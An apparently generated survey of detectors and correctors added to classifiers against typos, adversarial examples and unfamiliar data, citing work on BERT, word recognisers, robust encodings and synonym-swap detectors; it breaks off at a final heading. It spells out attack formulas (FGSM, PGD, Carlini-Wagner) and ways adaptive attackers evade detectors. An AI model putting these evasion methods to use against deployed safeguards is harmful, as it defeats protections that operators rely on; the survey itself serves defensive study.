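# Detectors added to trained classifiers against typos, adversarial inputs and unfamiliar data

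## What an added guard does and how it is scored

A trained classifier sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as spam and not spam or the ten digits, using rules fitted to labelled examples. It tends to do well on new inputs that resemble those examples. For any other input, it still returns one of its labels, often with high confidence and with no sign that the label may be wrong. A guard is a component that engineers add after training to correct, flag or reject inputs that the classifier would get wrong. The classifier it protects is called the main classifier. A detector is a guard that gives each input a score and rejects the input if the score passes a threshold. A word recogniser is a guard that rewrites possibly misspelled words before they reach the main classifier.

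Misspelled text is the most familiar problem. In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) give the example of a review that praises a film as "relentless and beautiful". A classifier labels it positive, but swapping two letters to make "beuatiful" turns the label negative, though any human reader would still recognize the praise.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly and on purpose so that a classifier mislabels it. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reproduces the standard illustration, two pictures of a panda that look identical. An image classifier labels the original correctly but labels the altered one a gibbon with high confidence.

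A classifier may also receive images of things outside its known classes. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) gave images of printed characters to a classifier of handwritten digits. It assigned them to digits with an average confidence of 92%, compared with 91% for random noise.

The panda and the review both have a correct label, so a guard could in principle recover it. A printed letter has no correct label among the ten digits, so the best a guard can do is refuse to classify it. The cases also differ in intent. Nobody produces the panda picture by accident, but a typo may be accidental or deliberate. Pruthi and colleagues point to spammers who misspell words to get past filters. Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Data*, distinguish new classes, which change the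 meaning of the data, from adversarial examples, which maliciously change only its surface. They also describe a combination of the two, in which an attacker alters an unfamiliar input to evade a detector.

Unfamiliar data, usually called out-of-distribution (OOD) data, comes from a different source than the training set. Some of it still fits the classifier's labels. Hendrycks and Gimpel counted product reviews as unfamiliar to a classifier of film reviews, but product reviews can also be positive or negative, so a detector that rejects one may be discarding a correct answer.

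### Why not retrain the classifier

The obvious alternative to adding a guard is to train the classifier on bad inputs. For adversarial examples this is called adversarial training, which means generating altered inputs during training, giving them the correct labels and fitting the classifier to them. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) reports that this cut a digit classifier's error rate under attack from 89.4% to 17.9%, after the network was enlarged from 240 to 1,600 units per layer. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used a stronger attack in training and likewise found that robust networks need much more capacity than ordinary ones. Its best network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, classified only 46% of images correctly under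 the strongest attacks tried.

Besides cost, reuse is a reason to prefer a guard. The survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes one form of adversarial training for text that builds the perturbation into a specific model's training objective, so a team with five models has to do it five times. Pruthi and colleagues train their word recogniser separately, on text that needs no class labels, and can put the same one in front of several classifiers.

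Retraining looks even less attractive for unfamiliar data, because nobody can collect samples of everything a classifier was not built for. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) make this argument for their detector, ODIN, in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*. ODIN leaves the trained network unchanged, and once it accepts an image, the network classifies the original image exactly as before.

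That last advantage is limited. The labels stay the same, but the system loses every good input that the detector rejects, and a word recogniser can replace a rare word that was correct. Some guards also involve retraining, although the definitions separate the two. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) fine-tune the classifier itself on a large collection of unrelated data so that its scores better separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs, and they choose settings that have a negligible effect on classification accuracy.

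### Where a guard sits and what it can do

A word recogniser W processes the raw text x before the main classifier C, so the combined system computes C(W(x)) and C never receives x. This kind of correction makes sense only when there is a right answer to recover.

A detector can instead use the intermediate values from the classifier's inner layers, which carry more information than the final label. For example, in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) trained an image classifier as usual, generated an adversarial version of each training image, and froze the classifier's weights. They then trained a small side network, branching off at one of the layers, to tell the originals from the altered copies. The side network outputs an estimate of the probability that an input is adversarial.

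The cheapest place is the output. The final layer of a neural classifier produces one raw score per class, the logits z₁, …, z_k. The softmax function turns them into numbers that sum to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_k))

Softmax turns logits of 2, 1 and 0 into 67%, 24% and 9%. Raising the first logit from 2 to 4 increases its share to 94%. This steepness is part of why classifiers assign such high probabilities to nonsense inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel warn against treating the largest softmax value as the literal probability of being right, but they found it useful as a relative measure because it tends to be lower on errors and unfamiliar inputs than on correct answers. Their detector rejects an input when this value is too low, and it needs no extra training.

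When a detector rejects an input, the system can call on a person. Metzen and colleagues suggest that an alarm in a semi-autonomous system could switch off autonomous operation and call for a person, with a warning that someone may be tampering. Hendrycks and Gimpel suggest that a medical classifier could flag difficult cases for a doctor. Whether this works depends heavily on how many alarms the person has to check.

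### How an attacker finds a small harmful change

Any claim about adversarial examples needs a limit on what the attacker may change, since an attacker without one could simply swap the panda for a gibbon. The limit is the perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), under some stated distance between the original x and the altered x′. Two distances dominate work on images:

- L-infinity is the largest change to any single value: maxᵢ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|.
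- L2 is ordinary straight-line distance: √(Σᵢ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)²).

L-infinity and L2 budgets permit different changes. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values. If values are scaled to run from 0 to 1, an L-infinity budget of 8/255 lets the attacker shift every value by about 3% of the range. Shifting them all by the full amount gives an L2 distance of about 1.74. An attacker with that L2 budget could instead change just three values from 0 to 1 and leave the rest untouched. Budgets under different distances are therefore not comparable, and neither are accuracies measured under them. For text, the natural budget is a count of edits. Pruthi and colleagues allow one or two character changes per sentence, only inside words of at least four letters and never to the first or last letter.

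To spend the budget well, the attacker turns the method of training around. Training computes how the loss J, a measure of how wrong the output is, responds to each weight in the network, and adjusts the weights to lower it. An attacker holds the weights fixed, computes how the loss responds to each value of the input, and adjusts the input to raise it. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues does this in one step:

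x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

Here y is the true label and ∇ₓ J is the gradient of the loss, with one number per input value. The step uses only the sign of each number, moving every input value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. With ε = 0.25, this single step gave a simple softmax classifier an error rate of 99.9% on handwritten digits.

Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear score, a weighted sum of the inputs, to explain why such small changes have such a large effect. If there are n inputs and the average size of a weight is m, the attack shifts the score by ε·m·n. For a CIFAR-10 image with ε = 8/255 and m = 0.1, the shift is 9.6, which is very large for a logit, though each input changes by only about 3% of its range. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. Their further claim, that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly, has less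 support, although the attack works whether or not it is true. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the premise and found more non-linearity along the attack direction than along random ones.

One big step can overshoot, so Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, take many small ones. Start from x′₀ = x and repeat:

x′ₙ₊₁ = Clip( x′ₙ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(x′ₙ, y)) )

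The step size α was 1 on the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255. Clip moves any value more than ε from the original back to the edge of the budget, and keeps it within the legal pixel range. For a budget of 8, their rule gives ten steps. Mądry and colleagues use essentially the same procedure, with random starting points inside the budget, and call it projected gradient descent. From 100,000 starts around each of a handful of images, the attack ended at very similar losses, which they took as evidence that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their conjecture is about classifiers without a guard, and adding a detector changes the function that the attacker has to maximize.

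Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, pose the problem the other way round. Instead of fixing a budget they search for the nearest image that the classifier assigns to a chosen wrong class t, by minimising

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · max( maxᵢ≠ₜ zᵢ − zₜ, −κ )

The first term keeps the change small. The second falls as the logit of class t rises relative to the largest other logit, and stops falling once t's logit is larger by κ, so a larger κ yields a more confident mistake. The constant c balances the two terms. Using logits matters because softmax probabilities vary over several orders of magnitude, and no single c would work across that range. Evaluations with this attack usually report the average distance between the original and altered inputs, which a useful guard should increase.

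### Counting successes and failures

A detector gives each input a score and rejects the input if the score crosses a threshold. The false-alarm rate is the share of clean, familiar inputs that it rejects, and the detection rate is the share of harmful or unfamiliar inputs that it rejects. Moving the threshold to raise the detection rate also raises the false-alarm rate, so either number means little alone. When Carlini and Wagner tested a pair of published detectors on CIFAR-10, catching 70% of adversarial images meant rejecting 40% of clean ones.

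To compare detectors without picking a threshold, most papers report the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen bad input gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen good one, so 50% is no better than guessing and 100% is perfect separation. A detector with a respectable AUROC can still raise many false alarms at a given threshold. In the tests by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, the plain softmax detector on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 89.3%, but when its threshold was set to catch 95% of unfamiliar images, it also rejected 34.9% of familiar ones.

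The AUROC also does not reflect how rare bad inputs are. Suppose a detector catches 95% of bad inputs and has a 5% false-alarm rate. About 79% of its alarms are genuine if one input in six is bad, as in those same tests, but fewer than 2% are genuine if one in a thousand is bad.

Papers disagree about which class is "positive". Liang and colleagues call familiar images positive, so their "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate" is the share of unfamiliar images the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of familiar ones. Hendrycks and colleagues call unfamiliar images positive, so their figure of almost the same name is the share of familiar images the detector rejects when it catches 95% of unfamiliar ones. For the softmax detector on CIFAR-10, the first paper reports 34.7% in one of its tests and the second reports an average of 34.9%, but these similar figures measure opposite errors.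 Papers still differ on this, and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) treats familiar data as positive. From here on, this report treats bad inputs as positive and converts results that use the other convention. For example, ODIN's headline improvement from 34.7% to 4.3% becomes a rise in detection rate from 65.3% to 95.7%, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The AUROC is the same under both conventions.

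Robust accuracy with detection measures how well a system holds up when an attacker can keep trying, which none of the measures above captures. A detector might catch 98% of a fixed set of altered images even though every original still has some altered version nearby that gets through. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) formally defines the measure in terms of the corresponding error rate. An input counts as a success only if the system labels the clean version correctly and, for every change within the budget, either gives the correct label or rejects. Rejecting the clean version counts as a failure, so a system cannot score well by rejecting everything, and a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate cannot score above 95%. Tramèr uses the measure to prove a close link between detecting adversarial examples and classifying them correctly.

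Nobody can try every change to an image, so an experiment can only measure how many inputs survive the attacks tried. Empirical robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and a weak attack can leave it well above the true value.

### What the attacker knows

Carlini and Wagner evaluate each detector against three attackers. The zero-knowledge attacker does not know that a detector exists and makes adversarial examples against the main classifier alone. This fixed attack is the easiest to detect.

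The perfect-knowledge attacker knows the whole system, including the detector's trained parameters, and searches for an input that fools both the classifier and the detector. Metzen and colleagues call this a dynamic adversary. Their attack follows the gradient as before, changing only the loss J, which becomes a weighted mix of the classifier's loss and the detector's. They also note that perfect knowledge is a strong assumption. A system often has to show users its labels, but it can keep the detector's score private.

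Carlini and Wagner include a limited-knowledge attacker because secrecy protects a detector less than one might hope. This attacker knows what kind of detector is in place and how its owners trained it, but has neither its parameters nor the exact training data. The attacker trains a substitute the same way on similar data, attacks the substitute with full knowledge of it, and tries the results on the real system. This can work because adversarial examples made for one network often fool another, a property known as transferability. Attacks by this attacker, or by one with full knowledge of the real system, are called adaptive, and many detectors that withstand fixed attacks fail against them.

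A detector that misses the zero-knowledge attack also fails against the limited-knowledge and perfect-knowledge attackers, who can use the same attack. One that withstands the perfect-knowledge attack will also withstand the limited-knowledge one. The limited-knowledge test therefore adds information only about detectors that pass the zero-knowledge test and fail the perfect-knowledge test. Accidental typos and stray photographs involve no attacker, so how useful a test is depends on whether its data resemble the accidents the system will meet.

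## Correcting misspelled words before classification

Many industrial text systems correct spelling first, then process the result with components designed for clean text, according to *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*. Pruthi and colleagues took the same approach with their word recogniser and tested it against an attacker who chooses the most damaging typo.

### How the recogniser reads a word

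People can read jumbled words with little trouble, at least when the first and last letters stay in place. Sakaguchi, Duh and colleagues designed a spelling corrector around this observation in *Robsut Wrod Reocginiton via Semi-Character Recurrent Neural Network* (2016), and Pruthi and colleagues extended it. The network receives each word as three groups of numbers: one marks the first letter, one marks the last letter, and one counts the letters in between without recording their order. With an alphabet of 66 characters, each word becomes 198 numbers.

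"Beautiful" therefore becomes a first letter b, a last letter l, and the inner letters a, e, f, i, t, u and u in no particular order. "Beuatiful" gets the same code. Dropping or adding an inner letter changes one count by one, and hitting a neighbouring key lowers one count and raises another, so the code stays close to the original. However, some real words also share a code, such as "casual" and "causal" or "form" and "from", and only the rest of the sentence can distinguish them.

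The corrector gets context from a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the sentence forwards and backwards, so its guess at each position draws on the words on both sides. At each position it picks one word from a fixed vocabulary of 10,000. In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton trained the network to recover the original text of film reviews after putting a random typo into each word. In an example from the instructions for their released code, it corrects "nicset atcing I have ever witsesed" to "nicest acting i have ever witnessed".

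The vocabulary is too small for everything people write. The 8,544 reviews in the dataset contain over 16,000 different words, and 5.25% of the words in the test reviews never occur in the training reviews. For a word it cannot place, the network outputs a symbol meaning "unknown", and the designer has to decide what the main classifier should get instead. Pruthi and colleagues tried three fallbacks:

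- Pass-through hands over the word exactly as the writer typed it, typo included.
- The neutral fallback replaces it with "a", a word about equally common in positive and negative reviews.
- The background fallback asks a second recogniser, trained on 54,000 other film reviews with a vocabulary of about 78,000 words.

An attacker will look for these rare words. Sakaguchi and colleagues measured accuracy only on words in the training vocabulary. Pruthi and colleagues object that a system could score 100% on such a test by learning a handful of words and ignoring the rest.

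### An attack on the recogniser and classifier together

The attacker can swap two adjacent inner letters, drop one, add one or replace one with a letter next to it on the keyboard. Besides the limits on word length and outer letters, the attacker cannot change very common words such as "the". TextAttack, an open-source toolkit for attacking text classifiers, includes its own version of the attack with the same rules.

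For one edit, the search tries every allowed change to every eligible word until the label flips. If none flips it, no attacker limited to one allowed edit could succeed on that sentence. For two edits, the search greedily keeps the single edit that left the classifier least confident, then tries every edit on the remaining words. This can miss a pair of edits that work only together, so the true accuracy under two edits may be lower than reported.

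Pruthi and colleagues run the search against the combined system C(W(x)) and report that system's accuracy under attack. Their instructions use the same attack command with and without the recogniser, which one extra flag switches on. With the flag set, each candidate typo goes through the recogniser before the classifier labels the sentence. If the recogniser repairs a typo, the attacker gains nothing and the search moves on to the next one. The attack is therefore adaptive, and for one edit it is exhaustive.

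The two-edit figures for protected systems are less reliable. In the code released for the smaller classifiers, the second edit starts from the recogniser's corrected output, whereas a real attacker can edit only the original text. This could make the figures too high or too low. The released code does not cover the BERT models, so it is unclear whether their results have the same problem.

Pruthi and colleagues also checked whether the edits changed what reviews meant. People's judgments matched the original sentiment for 48 of 50 reviews that the attack had successfully altered, and for 49 of 50 unaltered ones.

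### What the recogniser recovers, and what it costs

The main tests use BERT, a pretrained language model that Pruthi and colleagues fine-tuned to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The table gives the percentage of reviews BERT labels correctly when the attacker can use all four kinds of edit.

| Protection for BERT | No edits | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3 | 45.8 | 24.6 |
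| Training on random typos | 90.2 | 41.0 | 15.8 |
| Adversarial training | 89.6 | 47.0 | 20.2 |
| After the Deadline (spell checker) | 89.0 | 67.0 | 55.0 |
| Recogniser, pass-through | 89.8 | 68.0 | 58.5 |
| Recogniser, background | 89.3 | 73.0 | 67.5 |
| Recogniser, neutral | 88.3 | 75.0 | 68.0 |

One well-chosen edit lowers an unprotected BERT's accuracy below the 50% expected from random guessing. Adversarial training barely helps. Pruthi and colleagues found that the retrained models fitted their training examples well but failed when the attacker misspelled words they had not seen misspelled before. A recogniser's training is more direct, because it is trained with the correct form of every misspelled word, while the classifier is trained only on whether the whole review is positive.

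With the neutral fallback, accuracy stays at 88.3% after one or two letter swaps, as expected from the encoding. With pass-through, one swap lowers accuracy from 89.8% to 85.5% because unknown words reach BERT with their letters still in the wrong order. Added letters lower accuracy the most, to 78.0% with the neutral fallback.

How much accuracy a recogniser can recover depends on the classifier. BERT splits text into word pieces, so nearly every misspelling of "beautiful" produces a different input, and the attacker can try them until one works. A simpler classifier that looks up whole words treats all unrecognised strings as the same unknown word. Its accuracy starts at only 79.2% but stays at 58.6% under one edit, well above BERT's 45.8%. The neutral recogniser raises that only to 63.2%. So a good part of the recogniser's benefit to BERT comes from reducing the number of different inputs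 an attacker can produce through word pieces.

The neutral fallback lowers accuracy on clean reviews by 2.0 points. It gets 8.7% of words wrong when every eligible word contains a swap, and its error on correctly spelled text should be the same, because a swap leaves the code unchanged. It gains 29.2 points on attacked reviews, so it raises overall accuracy once about 6% of reviews contain an edit chosen to cause a misclassification. Pass-through gains less on attacked reviews but loses only half a point on clean ones, so it breaks even at about 2%. The break-even share would be higher for accidental typos, because a random typo rarely flips the predicted label.

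Pass-through seems a better choice than the neutral fallback for paraphrase detection, where the classifier decides whether two sentences mean the same thing. Without correction, BERT gets 89.0% of 200 clean pairs right, 60.0% under one edit and 31.0% under two. With pass-through it gets 89.0%, 84.5% and 81.5%, and with the neutral fallback 84.0%, 82.5% and 82.5%. The neutral fallback loses five points on clean text because it overwrites correctly spelled names, and a name can decide whether two news sentences are about the same event. Its lead under two edits is only two pairs out of 200, which is too few to mean much.

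### Why the most accurate recogniser is not the safest

The background version corrects spelling best. With a random typo in every eligible word, it gets 6.9% of words wrong, compared with 10.2% for pass-through and 10.6% for neutral. But the neutral version protects better against one edit for all four types of classifier that Pruthi and colleagues tested, by 1.6 to 3.6 points.

Their explanation is that an attacker needs only one output that fools the classifier, so the number of different outputs matters as well as the number of wrong ones. They call this property sensitivity. Take a sentence s and its n possible misspelled versions s′₁, …, s′ₙ. Let W be the recogniser, and let V turn its output into whatever the classifier actually receives. Then

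S = average over sentences of [ number of different values among V(W(s′₁)), …, V(W(s′ₙ)) ] / n

In their experiment they misspelled one randomly chosen word per sentence in every allowed way. Take "boring", with swaps and drops only. There are three swaps ("broing", "boirng", "bornig") and four drops ("bring", "boing", "borng", "borig"), so n = 7. The swaps all have the same code as "boring". One of the drops happens to be a real word. Suppose the main recogniser leaves "bring" alone and gives up on the other three drops, and the background model guesses as shown here:

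| Typed | Pass-through | Background | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| three swaps | boring | boring | boring |
| bring | bring | bring | bring |
| boing | boing | being | a |
| borng | borng | boring | a |
| borig | borig | brig | a |
| Wrong outputs | 4 of 7 | 3 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| Different outputs | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Sensitivity | 71% | 57% | 43% |

The background model repairs one more typo than the neutral fallback, but it also gives the attacker three different wrong words to try on the classifier instead of two. If "a" doesn't change the label, every typo that becomes "a" is useless to the attacker.

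For classifiers that read characters or word pieces, measured sensitivity over all four kinds of edit follows this order, at 30.3% for pass-through, 14.7% for background and 11.3% for neutral. A classifier that looks up whole words would treat "boing", "borng" and "borig" as the same unknown word, so pass-through should do as well as neutral, and both measure 11.3%. The two fallbacks also give that classifier the same accuracy under one edit, 63.2%.

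This account does not fit the results for a fourth classifier, which combines whole words with characters. Pass-through is nearly three times as sensitive as neutral with this classifier, yet both fallbacks leave it at 61.5% accuracy under one edit, and pass-through is a point ahead under two. The neutral fallback may also succeed because the word it inserts is harmless. Pruthi and colleagues chose "a" because it carries no sentiment, whereas a wrong guess from the background model might well be a word that does. Their experiments don't separate the effect of fewer outputs from the effect of harmless ones. A fallback that always inserted the same strongly positive word would have equally low sensitivity but would presumably protect the classifier much less.

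Sensitivity is also hard to compare across kinds of edit, because a word allows far more additions than swaps. "Boring" allows three swaps but about 130 additions, so a recogniser that always gave the same output would score 33% on swaps and under 1% on additions. The neutral version therefore scores 17.5% on swaps and 0.8% on additions, even though additions degrade it more.

### Giving confusable words the same code

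*Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) designs for few outputs from the start. It clusters words that typos can confuse with one another, gives each cluster one code and trains the classifier on the codes, without trying to recover the original word.

They start with 100,000 common English words and link two words if a single edit to each can produce the same string. "At" and "aunt" can both become "aut", so they are linked. In the simpler of their two methods, all words connected by a chain of links share a code. Nearly every typo of a listed word then gets the same code as the word itself, so an attacker has almost nothing left to vary.

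Chains can merge too much, however. "At" and "about" have no typo in common, but both have one in common with "abet", so a rare word forces two very common ones into the same cluster. The second method puts each word in its own cluster and keeps merging whichever pair most improves a combined score, until no merger helps:

score = γ · fidelity + (1 − γ) · stability

stability = − Σ ρ(w) · |B(w)|

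fidelity = − Σ ρ(w) · ‖v(w) − μ(w)‖²

Here ρ(w) is how often word w occurs, and |B(w)| is the number of different codes that w can turn into under the allowed typos. This is close to sensitivity, except that it counts codes instead of taking a share, and the designers optimise it directly. For fidelity, v(w) is a vector with a 1 in w's position and 0 everywhere else, and μ(w) is the frequency-weighted average of these vectors over w's cluster.

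For a cluster of two words with frequencies a and b, the loss of fidelity is 2ab/(a + b). Merging two words that each make up 1% of text gives a loss of 0.01, while merging one of them with a word a hundred times rarer gives a loss of about 0.0002. The method therefore tends to group rare words with common ones. The classifier then treats the shared code roughly as the common word, so it does worse on sentences that contain the rare one. Jones and colleagues set γ to 0.3, the value that gave the best robust accuracy on held-out film reviews.

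A string outside the list gets the code of the most frequent listed word it could be a typo of, so "aet" becomes "at" rather than "abet". Strings that could not be a typo of any listed word all share one code for unknown words.

Because the system encodes each word separately, Jones and colleagues can compute worst-case accuracy exactly. Their attacker can make one edit to the inner letters of every word in a sentence, which gives "the movie was miserable" 431,842,320 allowed versions, too many to run BERT on. But if, for example, the typos of the four words map to 1, 2, 1 and 3 different codes, the sentence has six possible encodings, and BERT has to run just six times. The sentence counts as correct only if all six get the right label. With the second clustering method, 66% of film reviews have one possible encoding, so no allowed typo can change their predicted label. Jones and colleagues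 count sentences with more than 10,000 encodings as failures, but these make up only 0.009% of the test data.

The same calculation is out of reach for the word recogniser. Its BiLSTM uses context, so a typo in one word can change the output for its neighbours, and nobody can work out the possible outputs word by word. Jones and colleagues therefore tested it, with the neutral fallback, using a limited search that tries only a few typos per word. These are average percentages correct over six language tasks, including sentiment and paraphrase detection:

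| System | Clean text | Limited search | Every allowed typo |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | 86.2 | 6.6 | not computable |
| BERT trained on random typos | 83.1 | 12.2 | not computable |
| Word recogniser + BERT | 78.2 | 35.3 | not computable |
| Codes from linked chains + BERT | 72.7 | 70.6 | 70.0 |
| Codes from scored merging + BERT | 76.1 | 73.4 | 71.3 |

The 35.3% is an upper bound on the recogniser's accuracy under attack. The 71.3% is guaranteed on those test sentences against any attacker who keeps to the allowed edits, even one who knows the system fully. Part of the gap comes from the size of the attack. Pruthi and colleagues allowed edits to at most two words, which gives about 5 million versions of an average film review, while allowing one edit in every word gives about 10⁹⁷. For the codes, four well-chosen typos already bring accuracy down to its worst-case level, so allowing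 edits to more words hardly matters.

Jones and colleagues also compare their 80.7% accuracy on film reviews, where every word could contain a typo, with the 75.0% that the recogniser kept under a single edit. This comparison somewhat favours the codes. Their BERT started at 93.8% on clean reviews and the earlier one at 90.3%, so some of the difference may come from a better classifier.

The codes lose a lot of meaning, and clean accuracy falls by 10.1 points on average. The loss ranges from 3.9 points on paraphrases in news text to 15.5 on MNLI, where the classifier judges whether one sentence follows from another. The codes beat plain BERT only if at least about one input in seven is under this kind of attack. They are also harder to add to a finished classifier than the recogniser is. One set of codes served all six tasks, but each classifier had to be trained to use it.

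If the attacker can only reorder inner letters, the loss in accuracy is much smaller. A word's first letter, last letter and sorted inner letters then determine its cluster, the same information the semi-character network uses. Reordering can't change a word's code, so accuracy is 81.4% both on clean text and in the worst case, 4.8 points below BERT's accuracy on clean text. A limited search over reorderings reduces the accuracy of BERT alone to 15.7%.

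### Edits outside the rules

Both defences depend on the attacker not changing a word's first or last letter. Two of the three groups of numbers in the recogniser's input encode those letters. Jones and colleagues build their clusters from the allowed edits, which keep both letters, so their guarantee does not cover "th" for "the".

*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) tests both guards against an attack called Charmer, with and without the rules against changing a word's first or last letter and editing a word twice. The guards are effective when the attacker follows these rules, but once the rules are removed, the attack succeeds every time. The paper concludes that such guards give a false sense of robustness and considers adversarial training more promising, although that method improved BERT's score by barely a point in the one-edit test by Pruthi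 and colleagues.

Whether this is a fair test depends on how well people can still understand the edited text. The limits exist because people can still read words with scrambled middles, and the check on 50 altered reviews covered only edits of that kind. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* replies that a sentence can keep its meaning even if one of its words becomes unreadable. That seems right for a long review with several opinions, but less so for a short one that depends on a single adjective. In any case, a spammer has no reason to leave the first letter of a word unchanged.

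Accidental typos can also fall outside the limits, and both groups generated their typos by rule instead of collecting them from real writers. Some unusual spellings are not mistakes. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* points out that "labor" and "labour" are both standard and that writers stretch a word like "wow" on purpose for emphasis. A recogniser that restores the plain form removes that emphasis, which a sentiment classifier could have used.

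## Altered words and typos in later text systems

A word recogniser cannot help when the attacker spells every word correctly. *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy", in which an attacker replaces "smart" and "sweet" with the supposed synonyms "impertinent" and "odoriferous". RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, labels the original positive with 99.9% confidence and the altered version negative with 56.3% confidence. The paper's detector is based on how uncommon the new words are.

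### Detecting replaced words

Attacks that swap in synonyms tend to pick rare ones. On IMDb, a set of long film reviews, an attack called PWWS takes synonyms from the lexical database WordNet, and its substitutes were typically about twelve times rarer in the training text than the words they displaced. The detector of Mozes and colleagues reverses the swap. It replaces every word rarer than a set frequency with its most frequent near-synonym, which turns the text X into X′. If y is the label the classifier gave X, and f(X)_y its confidence in that label, the detector raises an alarm when

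f(X)_y − f(X′)_y > γ

In the example, the detector restores "smart" and "sweet", and the classifier's confidence in "negative" falls from 56.3% to about 0.1%. Unaltered reviews contain rare words too, but their labels seldom depend on those words. The detector caught 76.4% of successful PWWS attacks on IMDb, with a false-alarm rate of 9.3%. On SST-2, which consists of single sentences about films, it caught 65.6%, with a false-alarm rate of 11.4%.

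An attacker who knows about this detector would choose common synonyms. When Mozes and colleagues limited the attacks to substitutes as frequent as the original words, the attacks became much less successful because fewer substitutes were available. They gave no figures and left the question open.

Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, ignore individual words and look at the whole text as the classifier represents it. BERT turns a text into 768 numbers just before its final layer. The method compresses these to 100 numbers, z, and describes the training texts of each class k by their mean μ_k and their covariance Σ_k, which records how the numbers vary together. The likelihood of a new text under class k is then proportional to

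exp( −½ (z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ_k⁻¹ (z − μ_k) )

The detector flags texts with low likelihood. It estimates the mean and covariance from the most tightly clustered subset of the training texts, because a few strange texts can distort both. It needs no adversarial examples for training.

Most word-level attacks stop as soon as the label flips, so the altered text ends up near the border between classes, where training texts are sparse. Yoo and colleagues tested their detector on four datasets (IMDb, SST-2, news topics and restaurant reviews), and it had the highest AUROC in 29 of 30 combinations of dataset, attack and classifier.

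Both methods now serve mainly as baselines. A recent successor, *RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026), uses ELECTRA, a language model trained to spot which words in a sentence another model has replaced. That task is close to the detector's own, so RTD-Guard uses ELECTRA unchanged. ELECTRA gives each word a probability of being a replacement, and the detector masks the five words with the highest probabilities. The main classifier then labels the text with and without the masks. If its confidence in the original label shifts by more than about 0.3, the detector raises an alarm.

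The table gives detection rates in percent at a false-alarm rate of 10%, with BERT as the main classifier. The IMDb figures come from Zhu and colleagues, and the SST-2 figures from Yoo and colleagues.

| Dataset and attack | Word frequency | Density | RTD-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, TextFooler | 84.6 | 96.6 | 98.5 |
| IMDb, PWWS | 88.2 | 88.2 | 98.1 |
| IMDb, BAE | 62.1 | 93.1 | 98.0 |
| IMDb, TextFooler with stricter similarity | 72.6 | 98.7 | 96.3 |
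| SST-2, TextFooler | 60.8 | 66.1 | not tested |
| SST-2, PWWS | 79.9 | 54.3 | not tested |
| SST-2, BAE | 34.7 | 48.0 | not tested |

BAE uses a language model to find words that fit the context, and these need not be rare, which explains the low figures for the frequency method. Short texts are a bigger problem. Both older methods do much worse on SST-2, where the median text has 16 words, than on IMDb, where it has 161. RTD-Guard's evaluation left SST-2 out, so its near-perfect results apply only to news items and long reviews. It is also slower than its description as "lightweight" suggests, taking 35.3 seconds for 2,444 news texts, compared with 8.9 seconds for the classifier alone.

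All of these figures come from fixed attacks. Yoo and colleagues also tried an attacker who knows roughly how their detector works and keeps replacing words after the label has flipped, to push the text deeper into the wrong class. On IMDb this lowered the AUROC by about 3 points for BERT and 5 for RoBERTa, to between 92% and 95%. The frequency method did slightly better against this attack than before, because the attacker had to change more words. Yoo and colleagues accept that an attacker with full access could evade the density score. They approximated such an attack and it succeeded, but the texts had more grammatical errors and strayed further from the original meaning. Since that attack did not optimise against the score directly, a better one might damage the text less visibly. The attacks on RTD-Guard were not designed to evade ELECTRA, which anyone can download and use to screen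 synonyms before submitting them.

Attacks can also make a detector raise false alarms. *RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025) adds words that set off the detector but leave the classifier's label correct, so that moderators waste time on the alarms and stop trusting them. The attack lowered the frequency method's accuracy by 62 points on average, and two other detectors' accuracy by about 39 points each.

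### What ordinary typing errors do to language models

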